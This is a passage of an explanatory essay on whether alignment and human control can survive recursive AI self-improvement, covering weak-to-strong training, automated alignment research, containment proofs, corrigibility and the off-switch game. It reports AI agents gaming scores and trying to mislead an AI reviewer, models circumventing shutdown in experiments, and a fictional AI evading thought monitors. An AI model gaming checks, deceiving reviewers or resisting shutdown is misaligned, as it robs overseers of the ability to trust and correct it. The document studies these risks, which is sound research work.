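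It is too early to dismiss subliminal learning. Nief and colleagues worked mainly with two small open models. The 2025 study found the effect reliably in larger OpenAI models, and because OpenAI doesn't publish details of how it trains models for customers, outsiders can't check whether LoRA explains that result too. In the open-model experiments, the student also began as a copy of its teacher, so those experiments don't show whether a trait could pass to a successor that started from new random weights or had a different design.

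### Weak teachers and strong students

When a machine passes on its goals deliberately, the main difficulty is that the teacher may understand less than the student. People would face this problem with the first superhuman machine, and each machine in the chain would face it with the next. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, looked for a version that OpenAI could study with the models it already had. They trained a small model on a task, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and then trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. They measured success by

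performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% of answers right, the ceiling is 90%, and the student gets 75%, the student has recovered half the gap.

When a model about as capable as GPT-2 taught GPT-4 to answer questions about language, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between its teacher's performance and its own performance when trained on correct answers. It could outperform its teacher because it already had most of the necessary knowledge, which the teacher's labels only had to draw out. When Burns and colleagues also rewarded GPT-4 for making confident predictions, it recovered nearly 80% of the gap. On chess puzzles, the best method used a chain of increasingly large models, each teaching the next. This gives some support to the idea that goals would survive many small handovers better than one large one.

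The results were much worse when the task was to predict which of a chatbot's answers people would prefer, which is the task closest to alignment. Burns and colleagues also pointed out two ways in which their experiments may have been too easy. GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of competent human writing, which included examples of good performance, but nobody can give a superhuman model examples of superhuman work. A future model might also predict human mistakes so well that it learned to reproduce them instead of the truth. All these experiments measured whether the student gave correct answers, which it could learn to do without sharing its teacher's goals.

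Later theory clarified the conditions for success. According to *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the main limits come from the teacher and the training objective. The teacher has to be fairly accurate, and its confidence has to match how often it is right. The student also can't train on the teacher's labels for too long, or it starts to learn the teacher's mistakes.

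The largest improvement came when AI did the research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, using two small open models as teacher and student and a set of human preferences between chat answers. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. After five more days, the AI agents had recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and costing about $18,000.

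Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics but 47% in programming. The second best recovered 75% in mathematics but made programming performance worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's full training system, performance improved by half a percentage point, which could have been chance. Anthropic thought the small gain might reflect the limits of a first attempt, since the researchers had tried only one idea with a simple way of scoring answers.

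Some agents also found ways to get a good score without solving the problem. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually correct, so it had the student choose that answer and ignored the teacher. The researchers were able to catch and disqualify these entries because they already had the correct answers. Nobody would have those answers when supervising a machine that knew more than any person.

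### Letting AI do the alignment research

AI already seems to be speeding up the development of new models at Anthropic, so alignment research will fall behind unless it speeds up too. Several AI companies therefore hope to hand much of that research to AI. The most favourable evidence for this plan comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In that study, teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and obeying disguised harmful requests.

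Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour on a single chip, and got back a score. This was the geometric mean of the improvements on three to five tests, so a method that did nothing for one test scored zero overall. The agents couldn't copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and the evaluator rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

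The best methods reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour. They also worked on a test the agents never saw, on models up to 4.7 times as large and, in almost every case, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents had only one test to improve on, their methods didn't work on other tests, so the variety of tests seems to have mattered.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers to propose methods, with up to eight hours for each idea. The researchers covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher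 $150, so making many attempts is a real advantage. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

Another experiment came closer to a real handover. Claude Sonnet 5 had to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model (158 on Epoch AI's index, compared with Sonnet's 156). Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. After training on the best set, which had about 2,400 examples, the early Opus scored 65% on an alignment audit. The version Anthropic released, which had gone through full alignment training, scored 72%.

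This is good evidence that a model can do useful alignment work on a slightly stronger one, but it doesn't show that a chain of such handovers would keep working. The early version had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet was trying to improve the score on the same audit used to measure the result. That audit covered only the same ten problems, and nobody tested whether the improvement would last through the long reinforcement learning used to make models more capable. The experiment also covered only one handover, and even a hundred successes in a row would be consistent with a 1% failure rate per handover.

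Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Ten built training data that imitated the tests, and eight tried to mislead the AI reviewer that had to approve their plans. None of this affected the reported results. But the reviewer and the model that confirmed each case of cheating were also Claude Opus 4.8, so the count could leave out cheating that Claude is bad at noticing in its own work. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might be able to manipulate the tests themselves.

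### Who vouches for the next machine?

Chen and colleagues deliberately chose problems that existing tests can measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that the most important parts of alignment research can't be measured that way. They consider a plan in which each AI, Agent N, helps people study its successor, Agent N+1. The study ends with an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 isn't scheming (secretly pursuing its own objective). If that probability looks high enough, Agent N+1 is deployed and helps assess Agent N+2.

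Even if the agents aren't sabotaging the research, Bowkis and colleagues think the plan could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong. Somebody has to judge how much a model's good behaviour in tests reveals about what it would do with real power, and no one can safely check by giving it that power. Researchers trying to make a model more capable don't have this problem, because they can soon tell from its scores if an idea is bad.

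Scientists in every field make mistakes of judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a new theory changed their minds. In other sciences, such mistakes can usually go uncorrected for a while without serious harm. But if researchers wrongly conclude that a powerful AI is safe, they may discover the mistake only after they have released it.

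Human alignment researchers face the same difficulty, but Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes made by AI systems doing this work to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. Some of the remaining mistakes may be ones no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. AI can also produce far more research than people have time to check, and some of its arguments may be too hard for people to follow.

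Copies of the same model are also likely to make the same mistakes. Experiments on automated research show how similar their ideas can be. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy used the same basic technique. The agents in the weak-to-strong study also settled on similar ideas unless the researchers gave them different starting points.

This makes it dangerous to add up evidence as if every piece were independent. Suppose people start with even odds that a new machine is scheming, and Agent N then writes ten papers about it. Each paper is certain to reach a favourable conclusion if the machine isn't scheming, and has a 50% chance of doing so if it is. If all ten are favourable and independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten depend on one assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false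 they would all be favourable whether or not the machine was scheming. The probability of scheming is then about 9%, even though the only mistake in the ten papers is sharing the assumption.

Bowkis and colleagues discuss two possible remedies. One is to train agents on research tasks that people can check, and hope that they also become reliable on the tasks that people can't. But people would need to be able to judge the harder tasks to know whether this had worked. The other is to break a hard question into easier ones, perhaps by having two AIs debate it while a person judges the points where they disagree. Some of the smaller questions would still be matters of judgement, and existing versions of this method have no good way to combine answers that depend on shared assumptions.

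Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could be used to train agents to judge these less clear-cut questions. That may help, but as with the first remedy, someone would have to show that the method still worked where there were no correct answers to compare with.

The evidence on each side concerns different kinds of research, so both sides could be right. Chen and colleagues agree that their results may not extend to work that is hard to supervise. They also expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability if the worst failures appear only after a model has been working for days, because each experiment would then take much longer. Bowkis and colleagues don't measure whether reviewers miss more mistakes in AI research than in human research, but they suggest ways to find out, such as hiding errors in a set of papers and seeing which review methods catch them. Until someone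 does this, it is reasonable to think AI can lower the risk from known failures, but much less clear that people can use it to establish when a successor is safe.

### The last alignment work people do

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer raises a more basic objection in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026). He argues that fully automating alignment research is close to a contradiction in terms, because building the automated researcher would be "the last bit of alignment work we do". Once people stop taking part, the combined system they have started is either aligned with humanity or it isn't, and it will use whatever it discovers about alignment according to the goals it already has.

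The objection resembles the problem in Good's remark that the first machine must be docile enough to explain how to control it. It also limits repair. An automated researcher could correct many faults in its successors, but if its own idea of what people want were slightly wrong, it would use that idea as the standard and "repair" machines that had got it right. Conitzer allows one possible exception, where the system simulates people so faithfully that consulting the simulations amounts to asking real people. Nobody can do this now, and a less faithful simulation would depend on the system's own model of people, which might itself be wrong.

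The first system may not have to be perfect. It might be enough for it to be disposed to look for its own mistakes and to defer to people about what counts as one. Conitzer's either-or gives this possibility too little weight, since a system with some flaws might still improve. But people would have to get that disposition right before they stepped back, and then rely on it surviving every later handover.

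Keeping people involved would avoid the objection, and Conitzer thinks AI should help with alignment research. But he doubts that people could keep up with a fast process, or that they would reject a superhuman AI's recommendation about an even more capable one. Human judges may already find it hard to go against a simple program that labels a defendant high-risk. He says an automated alignment process would be better than nothing if people are going to start recursive self-improvement anyway, but he compares relying on it to a "Hail Mary", a desperate long pass at the end of an American football game.

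The companies closest to trying this don't claim to have an answer. In another passage quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic says that how the alignment problems get solved, or don't, is "something we are the least certain about". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, which the company hopes could also work on alignment. It also says that "we do not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full recursive self-improvement, and that nobody can assume alignment will keep pace with capability. Both companies have commercial reasons to sound confident, which makes their admissions of uncertainty more credible.

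## Can people control a machine more intelligent than they are?

Some computer scientists think that nobody could show a superintelligence to be safe, however good alignment research becomes. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) bases this claim on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will finish or run forever. Turing proved in the 1930s that no single program can do this correctly for every program and input.

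### No checker works for every program

Suppose somebody has written a perfect checker, which takes any program and its input and reports whether running the program would harm people. Alfonseca and colleagues show that the checker could then do something impossible:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program that first runs T on I, cut off from the outside world, and then does something that harms people.
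3. The new program reaches the harmful step only if T finishes.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether T finishes.

A checker that could always tell whether a program would harm people would solve the halting problem, so it can't exist. Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligent machine containable if some strategy blocks it whenever there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it act. That strategy would need the checker, so they conclude that containment is impossible too.

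Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) reach a similar result more directly in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They imagine an AI built to fool its checker. The AI contains a copy of the checker and runs it on its own code, then misbehaves if the checker calls it safe and behaves well if the checker calls it unsafe.

The mathematics is sound, but it has nothing to do with intelligence, because even a very simple program can contain a harmful step that depends on whether another program finishes. To apply the theorem to superintelligence in particular, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, with the state of the world as its input.

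*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, rejects this assumption. Nobody has a method that will prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, engineers have no method for judging every program, but they can still judge a particular one, and they can choose to build one that is easy to judge. A person could carry out any program with pencil and paper, but people mostly carry out the ones that help with what they are doing, and an AI could do the same.

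The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but not a cautious one that approves only the programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest. Such a checker would reject many harmless programs, which is tolerable if developers can rewrite a program until it passes. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that existing proof methods work only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a machine meant to deal with epidemics or poverty couldn't be that simple. They may be right, but that is a claim about engineering, which doesn't follow from the halting problem.

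### Building a machine that people can check

Melo and colleagues think developers should build AI from parts with proven properties and make sure that it always halts. A neural network already halts each time it produces an output, because it performs a fixed number of operations. Someone could then, in principle, test it on every possible input, but there are far too many to do this in practice. An input of only 300 bits, less than forty characters of ordinary text, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

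Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter. A second program checks each output, and if the output fails, the system gives a harmless default answer instead. This guarantees that every output passes the check. But someone has to write a checking program that recognises harm, and they accept that this is the main difficulty. If the output were a superintelligence's design for a new kind of factory, the program would have to work out what the factory would do.

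Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that a guarantee for one fixed system doesn't cover what that system becomes after modifying itself. He proves that no algorithm can determine, for every self-modifying system, whether a safety property will survive the next modification. Adding a supervisor doesn't solve this, because a supervisor able to check a general AI would have to be a general AI itself and would need checking too. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can keep its guarantee automatically.

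The CSER reply also applies here. Developers don't need a method that covers every possible self-modification, since they could build a machine that makes no change without a proof that the change is safe. Gumbau Mezquita counts this as giving up some of the machine's generality, and Löb's theorem makes such proofs harder to get than one might expect. So the result does show that safety can be a disadvantage in an intelligence explosion, because a developer who wants guarantees has to forbid some harmless improvements that a less careful competitor can make.

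*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* makes the stronger claim that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave in irreducible and unpredictable ways. That doesn't follow from the undecidability theorems alone, because a machine that can run an unpredictable program may never run one.

### Yampolskiy's wider case

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy collects arguments from several fields and concludes that people could make advanced AI safer but could never fully control it. One argument is the paradox that a perfectly obedient machine can't follow an order to disobey, because obeying the order would mean disobeying it. This shows that no machine can follow every possible order, but the same is true of any employee, and employers can still direct their employees' work.

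His example of a self-driving car is more useful. A passenger says "stop the car", and the car could respond in four ways:

- It brakes at once, in the middle of the motorway.
- It pulls over at the first safe place.
- It guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- It doesn't wait for an order at all, and stops at a gym because it thinks the passenger needs exercise.

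The passenger decides less with each successive car, although the later cars may serve the passenger better. Nobody would want the first car, so asking for a helpful machine already means asking for one that uses its own judgement. The last car might be aligned with its passenger's interests, but the passenger no longer controls it.

Yampolskiy's standard is full control, and even a small failure rate matters when a machine makes many decisions. Alfonseca and colleagues allow that a checker's error rate might be arbitrarily small, though not zero. If one decision in a billion were disastrous and the machine made a million decisions a day, people could expect a disaster in a little under three years. But most errors aren't disasters, and people can live with a fairly high error rate if they can correct the errors, as they do with one another all the time. In an article by Yuan (2021), Alfonseca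 compares controlling a machine of human-level intelligence to controlling a human being in all circumstances, which nobody can do either.

So the more useful question is whether a machine would let people correct it.

### Why a machine might resist correction

Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong brought the idea of corrigibility into the research literature in 2015. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates their proposal as five conditions:

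1. The machine shuts down when people press its shutdown button.
2. It doesn't try to stop them from pressing it.
3. It doesn't press the button itself or manipulate people into pressing it.
4. Any machines it builds also respect shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The fourth condition is essential in an intelligence explosion because people would lose control after one generation if a corrigible machine built an incorrigible successor.

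Meeting all five conditions at once is hard. A machine can have a reason to resist shutdown even without a survival instinct. The computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that a robot told to fetch coffee can't do so if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Suppose the robot expects a score of 100 for finishing its task. If shutting down scores 50, it will try to keep people away from the shutdown button. If its designers raise the shutdown score to 150, it will try to get itself shut down, perhaps by frightening someone into pressing the button. The designers could instead make the shutdown score always equal the score the robot would otherwise have expected. The robot would then be indifferent to whether the button is pressed, but it would also have no reason to repair a broken button or put one on its successor.

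Nayebi proves more generally that if a machine maximises a single stream of reward, no choice of reward meets all five conditions in every environment where the machine can switch itself off, tamper with its reward, or collect reward in situations people would consider catastrophic.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot whose goal is to satisfy a human's preferences, but which is uncertain what they are. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. If the human always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action would be good or bad. The robot can then use the human's decision as information about the action. If the human presses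 the switch, the action would have been bad, so stopping serves the robot's own goal.

Real people make mistakes, and a simplified version of the game shows how much this matters. The machine thinks its action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise. The human judges wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Acting at once is worth

10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1)

If the machine defers, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth

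10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e)

Between these two options, the machine prefers to defer only while 1 − p is greater than e. In other words, it defers only while it thinks it is more likely to be wrong than the human is. (It could also switch itself off for a score of 0, which beats deferring if p is less than e.)

| Machine's confidence (p) | Human's error rate (e) | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Preferred |
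|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 2 | 4 | Defer |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 9 | 7.5 | Act |
| 0.95 | 0.01 | 9 | 9.4 | Defer |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 9.98 | 9.89 | Act |

From the first row to the second, the human and the off switch stay the same, and only the machine's confidence increases. If each successor understands people better than its predecessor did, 1 − p keeps shrinking. The human's error rate probably won't shrink as fast, and it may rise as the proposals get harder to understand, so eventually a successor would have no reason to defer.

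If the machine's confidence is justified, this isn't obviously bad for people. Of 100 actions like the one in the second row, 95 would be good and 5 bad, for a total of 900. With the human in charge, 76 good actions and one bad one would go ahead, for a total of 750. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

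The machine may overestimate how much it knows. If it believes that p is 0.95 when the true figure is 0.6, it will bypass the human and get an average of 2 instead of 4. This machine would therefore ignore the off switch when it is confidently mistaken about what people want, which is when they need the switch most.

A machine has more reason to defer to a human when a bad action would do more harm. If the harm is L instead of 10, a machine with 95% confidence will defer to a human who errs 20% of the time when L is more than 47.5. If L is 1,000, it will defer until its confidence reaches about 99.75%. But this requires the machine to rate those outcomes as badly as people do, and a machine with the wrong idea of what people value might not.

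Designers could try to keep the machine deferential by keeping it uncertain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this makes it less useful, and that the loss is larger when it has more actions to choose from. A superintelligence would have an enormous range of options, so the loss would be especially large.

### What the game leaves out

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops this assumption and solves the game for any pattern of human error and any beliefs the machine might have. In this solution, the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

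The original game also treats the human's decision as the machine's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it wants to know and then decide for itself. Yudkowsky has raised a related problem, known as the problem of fully updated deference. Once the machine has learned everything it thinks people can teach it, it gains no new information from their objections. If its method of learning about human values was flawed, it will still be wrong at that point and will no longer defer to people who object.

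A superintelligence would also know many things that its overseers don't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that a machine may then avoid shutdown even if the human is perfectly rational, because a rational person who lacks information can still make the wrong decision. Better communication doesn't necessarily solve this, since giving either side more information can make the machine defer either more or less.

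Even so, a more capable machine might explain its proposals better, which would reduce the human's error rate. That is the best reason to hope that deference could last through several generations of successors. But the explanations would have to be honest, and people would have to be able to understand them.

### Making deference independent of confidence

In the off-switch game, a machine defers because deferring has the better expected result. Nayebi would instead make deference outrank everything else. The machine would have five scores, for waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. They are weighted in that order, heavily enough that the lower scores can't together outweigh a higher one. For example, suppose waiting scores +100, acting without permission scores −100, and the task score must be between −10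 and +10. Acting without permission then lowers the first score by 200 and raises the task score by at most 20. Ignoring the other three scores, waiting gives the higher total, however high a probability the machine assigns to its own judgment being right.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines a similar idea with uncertainty about what people want. With non-Archimedean utilities, no amount of a lesser good adds up to a greater one.

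Nayebi proves that his design still works approximately if the machine has learned each score imperfectly, and he extends the result to machines that make copies of themselves. The chance of a failure stays below a limit that grows with the size of the errors. But those errors have to stay small in situations unlike the training data, and a superintelligence would meet or create many of these. Nayebi accepts that this is the main remaining problem. He also shows that corrigibility doesn't guarantee good results, since people can approve a harmful action.

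The philosopher Elliott Thornley has tried to make the machine indifferent to how long it runs. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), he proved that, under fairly standard assumptions about rational choice, an agent will try to prevent shutdown if it expects to do better by staying on, and will try to cause shutdown if it expects to do better that way. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what happens next, not about whether it has tampered with the shutdown button.

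Thornley proposes training agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent prefers ten coins to five when both runs last an hour or both last a year, but it has no preference between an hour-long run and a year-long one. Having no preference is different from rating the runs equally. An agent that rated an hour with five coins equal to a year with a thousand would prefer the hour if it came with one more coin, but Thornley's agent would still have no preference. It therefore has no reason to give up even one coin to change when people shut it down.

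*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes experiments in which Carissa Cullen and her colleagues trained agents like this in small grid worlds. The agents collected coins and could press a button to make the game last longer. They learned to pick long and short games about equally often, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in each.

Thorstad objects that this would make an agent much less useful. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long game offers 100. An agent that picks each half the time collects about 50 coins on average, but it gets a perfect score on Cullen's measure of usefulness because it collects as many coins as it can in a game of each length. We often want a machine to keep itself running, for example by recharging its battery before a long job. Thornley has argued that his agents could stay useful by pursuing their goals as if nothing they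 did could affect how long they run. That would reduce the loss of usefulness, but the agents wouldn't recharge their batteries unless the designers dealt with batteries separately. The designers would also have to make sure that any successor an agent built had the same unusual preferences.

### Is shutdown really so hard?

Thorstad thinks the problem may be smaller than it looks. He compares such a machine to his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting from the pavement but drops it when told to. A machine might likewise prefer to keep running until somebody objects, and then prefer to stop. An urgent request to shut down is also evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, so even a machine that cares only moderately about people would have a reason to comply.

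This is a good objection to treating resistance as inevitable, but it assumes the machine cares somewhat about people. Researchers wanted corrigibility partly as a safeguard in case they failed to make it care. Thorstad replies that a machine could fall short of perfect alignment and still care enough to avoid killing everyone when warned. Nobody has established how likely that middle case is for a superintelligence.

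Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, which implies that a trained agent in a new situation will probably avoid shutdown. They assume that every goal consistent with the agent's training is equally likely, so the agent learns nothing from training about how to behave in situations it hasn't met. Real models do generalise, so in his example, a model that has learned not to steal ordinary snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one.

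Some current models have avoided being shut down in experiments, though instructions to allow shutdown made this less common. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction gave shutdown priority over every other instruction, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%.

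But Google DeepMind researchers found that the three models they tested stopped resisting shutdown when told exactly how to comply. The models also stopped resisting when told that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A model trying to survive should have resisted more after hearing that, so the models had probably been confused about which instruction took priority. This is reassuring about their motives, but confusion can still prevent a machine from being shut down. Researchers will also need to test shutdown during many other kinds of work, and *ShutdownMod* (2026) offers a way to turn a record of any agent's task into such a test.

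### Three levels of outcome

How much control people need depends on what they are trying to control. In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group organised by FAR.AI, a non-profit organisation for AI safety, that tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to start recursive self-improvement. Some of the suggestions were practical, such as fixing weaknesses in computer security. Others were much more ambitious, such as making sure that the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks that the suggestions differed so much because people were imagining three different outcomes:

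| Level | What the AI can do | What people would need to control it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hack systems and prove theorems far better than today's AI, but still act mostly in the digital world | Secure computers and automated laboratories |
| 2 | Run factories, build robots and launch probes by itself, while reasoning in terms people understand | Power over physical infrastructure as well |
| 3 | Understand the world through concepts that people can't grasp | Unknown |

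The last column is partly an inference. Conitzer links the first level to better security but doesn't set out a plan for the others.

He compares the third level to asking your dog whether you should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can tell you whether it would rather have dinner or go to the park, but it has never been abroad, and even after the move it won't understand what the alternative was. A superintelligence might sincerely want to know what we think of its plans and still be unable to get a useful answer.

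In the off-switch game, this would push the human's error rate towards 50%, the same as tossing a coin. At 50%, deferring is worth half as much as acting, whatever the machine's confidence, so a machine that estimates its plan is even slightly more likely to be good than bad will act. If its designers made it always defer, people could still switch it off, but they wouldn't know when to.

Some people doubt that the third level is possible because they think human intelligence is universal, so we can understand anything with enough time and patience. Conitzer isn't convinced. Physicists can predict the results of quantum experiments without much intuitive grasp of why they happen. He imagines aliens who have the same problem with ordinary moving objects. They could predict the result of any experiment with these objects but couldn't come up with the idea of the wheel, so being able to check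 a prediction doesn't guarantee being able to think of the possibilities.

Conitzer notes that Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* doesn't seem to expect the third level, and perhaps not even the second. It says that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use. But he doesn't know of anyone who has worked out which level to expect. Until someone does, relying on a plan that works only at the first level, such as better computer security, means betting that the explosion will stop there.

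### Who thinks control is possible?

Few prominent researchers think people could control a superintelligence by force or by outwitting it. Researchers disagree mainly about whether developers could build one that people wouldn't need to overpower.

Russell thinks people could control a machine more intelligent than they are if they stopped giving machines fixed objectives. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposed machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. These machines would start out uncertain about what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour. The off-switch game is the formal case for this approach, so the game's weaknesses apply to the approach too. Today's leading models weren't built this way. Russell also wrote in the book that researchers were only beginning to understand the aims of even simple decision-making systems, let alone machines able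 to design their own successors.

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, but each has a different answer. Bengio would avoid giving the machine goals. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", which would form theories about the world and answer questions with honest probabilities, but wouldn't try to bring anything about. It would have no reason to resist shutdown, and people could use it to check the plans of AI agents. But someone could easily turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answers. Even if Bengio's system were safe, other developers could still build agents because agents are more profitable.

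Hinton thinks people will not be able to keep a more intelligent machine submissive. In 2025 he suggested building machines that care for people as a mother cares for her baby, because that is the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He expects such machines wouldn't want to remove their maternal instinct, since they wouldn't want people to die. This fits the finding that a realistic agent protects its present goals. But Hinton admits he doesn't know how to create the instinct. A baby influences its mother without being in charge of her, so although Hinton's machines would be aligned, people would have given up control in the sense of being able to choose the direction and reverse it.

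LeCun is the most optimistic of the three. He argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers can build in the objectives they want. In the design he set out in 2022, the machine predicts the results of possible actions and chooses the actions that best meet its objectives. Some of these objectives are hard-wired, so learning can't change them. He has suggested that the hard-wired objectives include submission to humans and empathy, along with many simple rules such as not running people over. He also doubts that language models will lead to human-level intelligence, so he doesn't regard their failures as evidence against his own design.

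An objective that training can't alter would be an advantage over current models, whose goals nobody writes down. But a machine with the objective "don't harm people" would have to recognise harm through concepts it had learned, because harm can't be measured the way temperature can. It would then search very hard for plans that satisfied the rule as those concepts defined it. Hard-wired objectives also constrain only the machine that has them. That machine could build a successor without them unless they also covered the design of successors.

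Yudkowsky and Soares are the most pessimistic about current methods. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems without understanding them, so a superintelligence would end up with strange goals that nobody chose, and people would lose any conflict with it. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but the first serious failure with a superintelligence could kill everyone. According to Conitzer, in the book's fictional account of a takeover, an AI gradually comes to think in its own concepts, which makes safeguards that look for dangerous thoughts useless.

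Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion differs from Yampolskiy's, though the two are easy to confuse. Yampolskiy thinks that full control of a superintelligence is impossible, so more research can reduce the danger but not eliminate it. Yudkowsky thinks that an aligned superintelligence is possible in principle and has said that people could probably build one quickly if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He and Soares want an international halt because they don't expect anybody to work out how to align a superintelligence before a company builds one.

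## Could people slow or stop the process once it is under way?

If countries don't agree to the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want, people may have to slow or stop an improvement loop that is already running. To do that, they would need to understand what the machines were doing and have time to react between one generation and the next. Rival developers would also have to agree to stop or be forced to.

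### How much time would people have?

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published in September 2026, estimates how much AI progress could speed up. Its 22 authors include Alan Chan of the research centre GovAI (the first author), Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They assume that AI does all the research, the stock of chips stays fixed and nothing else slows progress. Using average figures from three fields of AI research, they calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, so that a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

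The average figures include a λ of 1.40, although duplicated effort should keep λ at or below 1. If λ is 1 and its ratio to β stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. More seriously, the plausible range for two of the three fields includes values at which progress would slow down. A tenfold pace is therefore a possibility to prepare for rather than a forecast. METR's estimate for Anthropic in late 2026 was a factor of about two.

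*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence on how quickly people respond now. In one case at OpenAI, a monitoring system flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. When people at Anthropic review a transcript, they almost always do so within a week of the AI producing it. Laws take much longer. New York enacted its RAISE Act, which covers the most advanced AI models, in December 2025. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), it takes effect in January 2027.

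| Human step | Time taken | Equivalent progress at ten times today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops a run after a person starts reviewing it | 2.5 hours | About a day |
| Anthropic staff review a transcript | Up to a week | Up to 10 weeks |
| OpenAI pauses training to repair its security | 11 days | Nearly 4 months |
| US companies set minimum standards after signing an accord | 4 months | More than 3 years |
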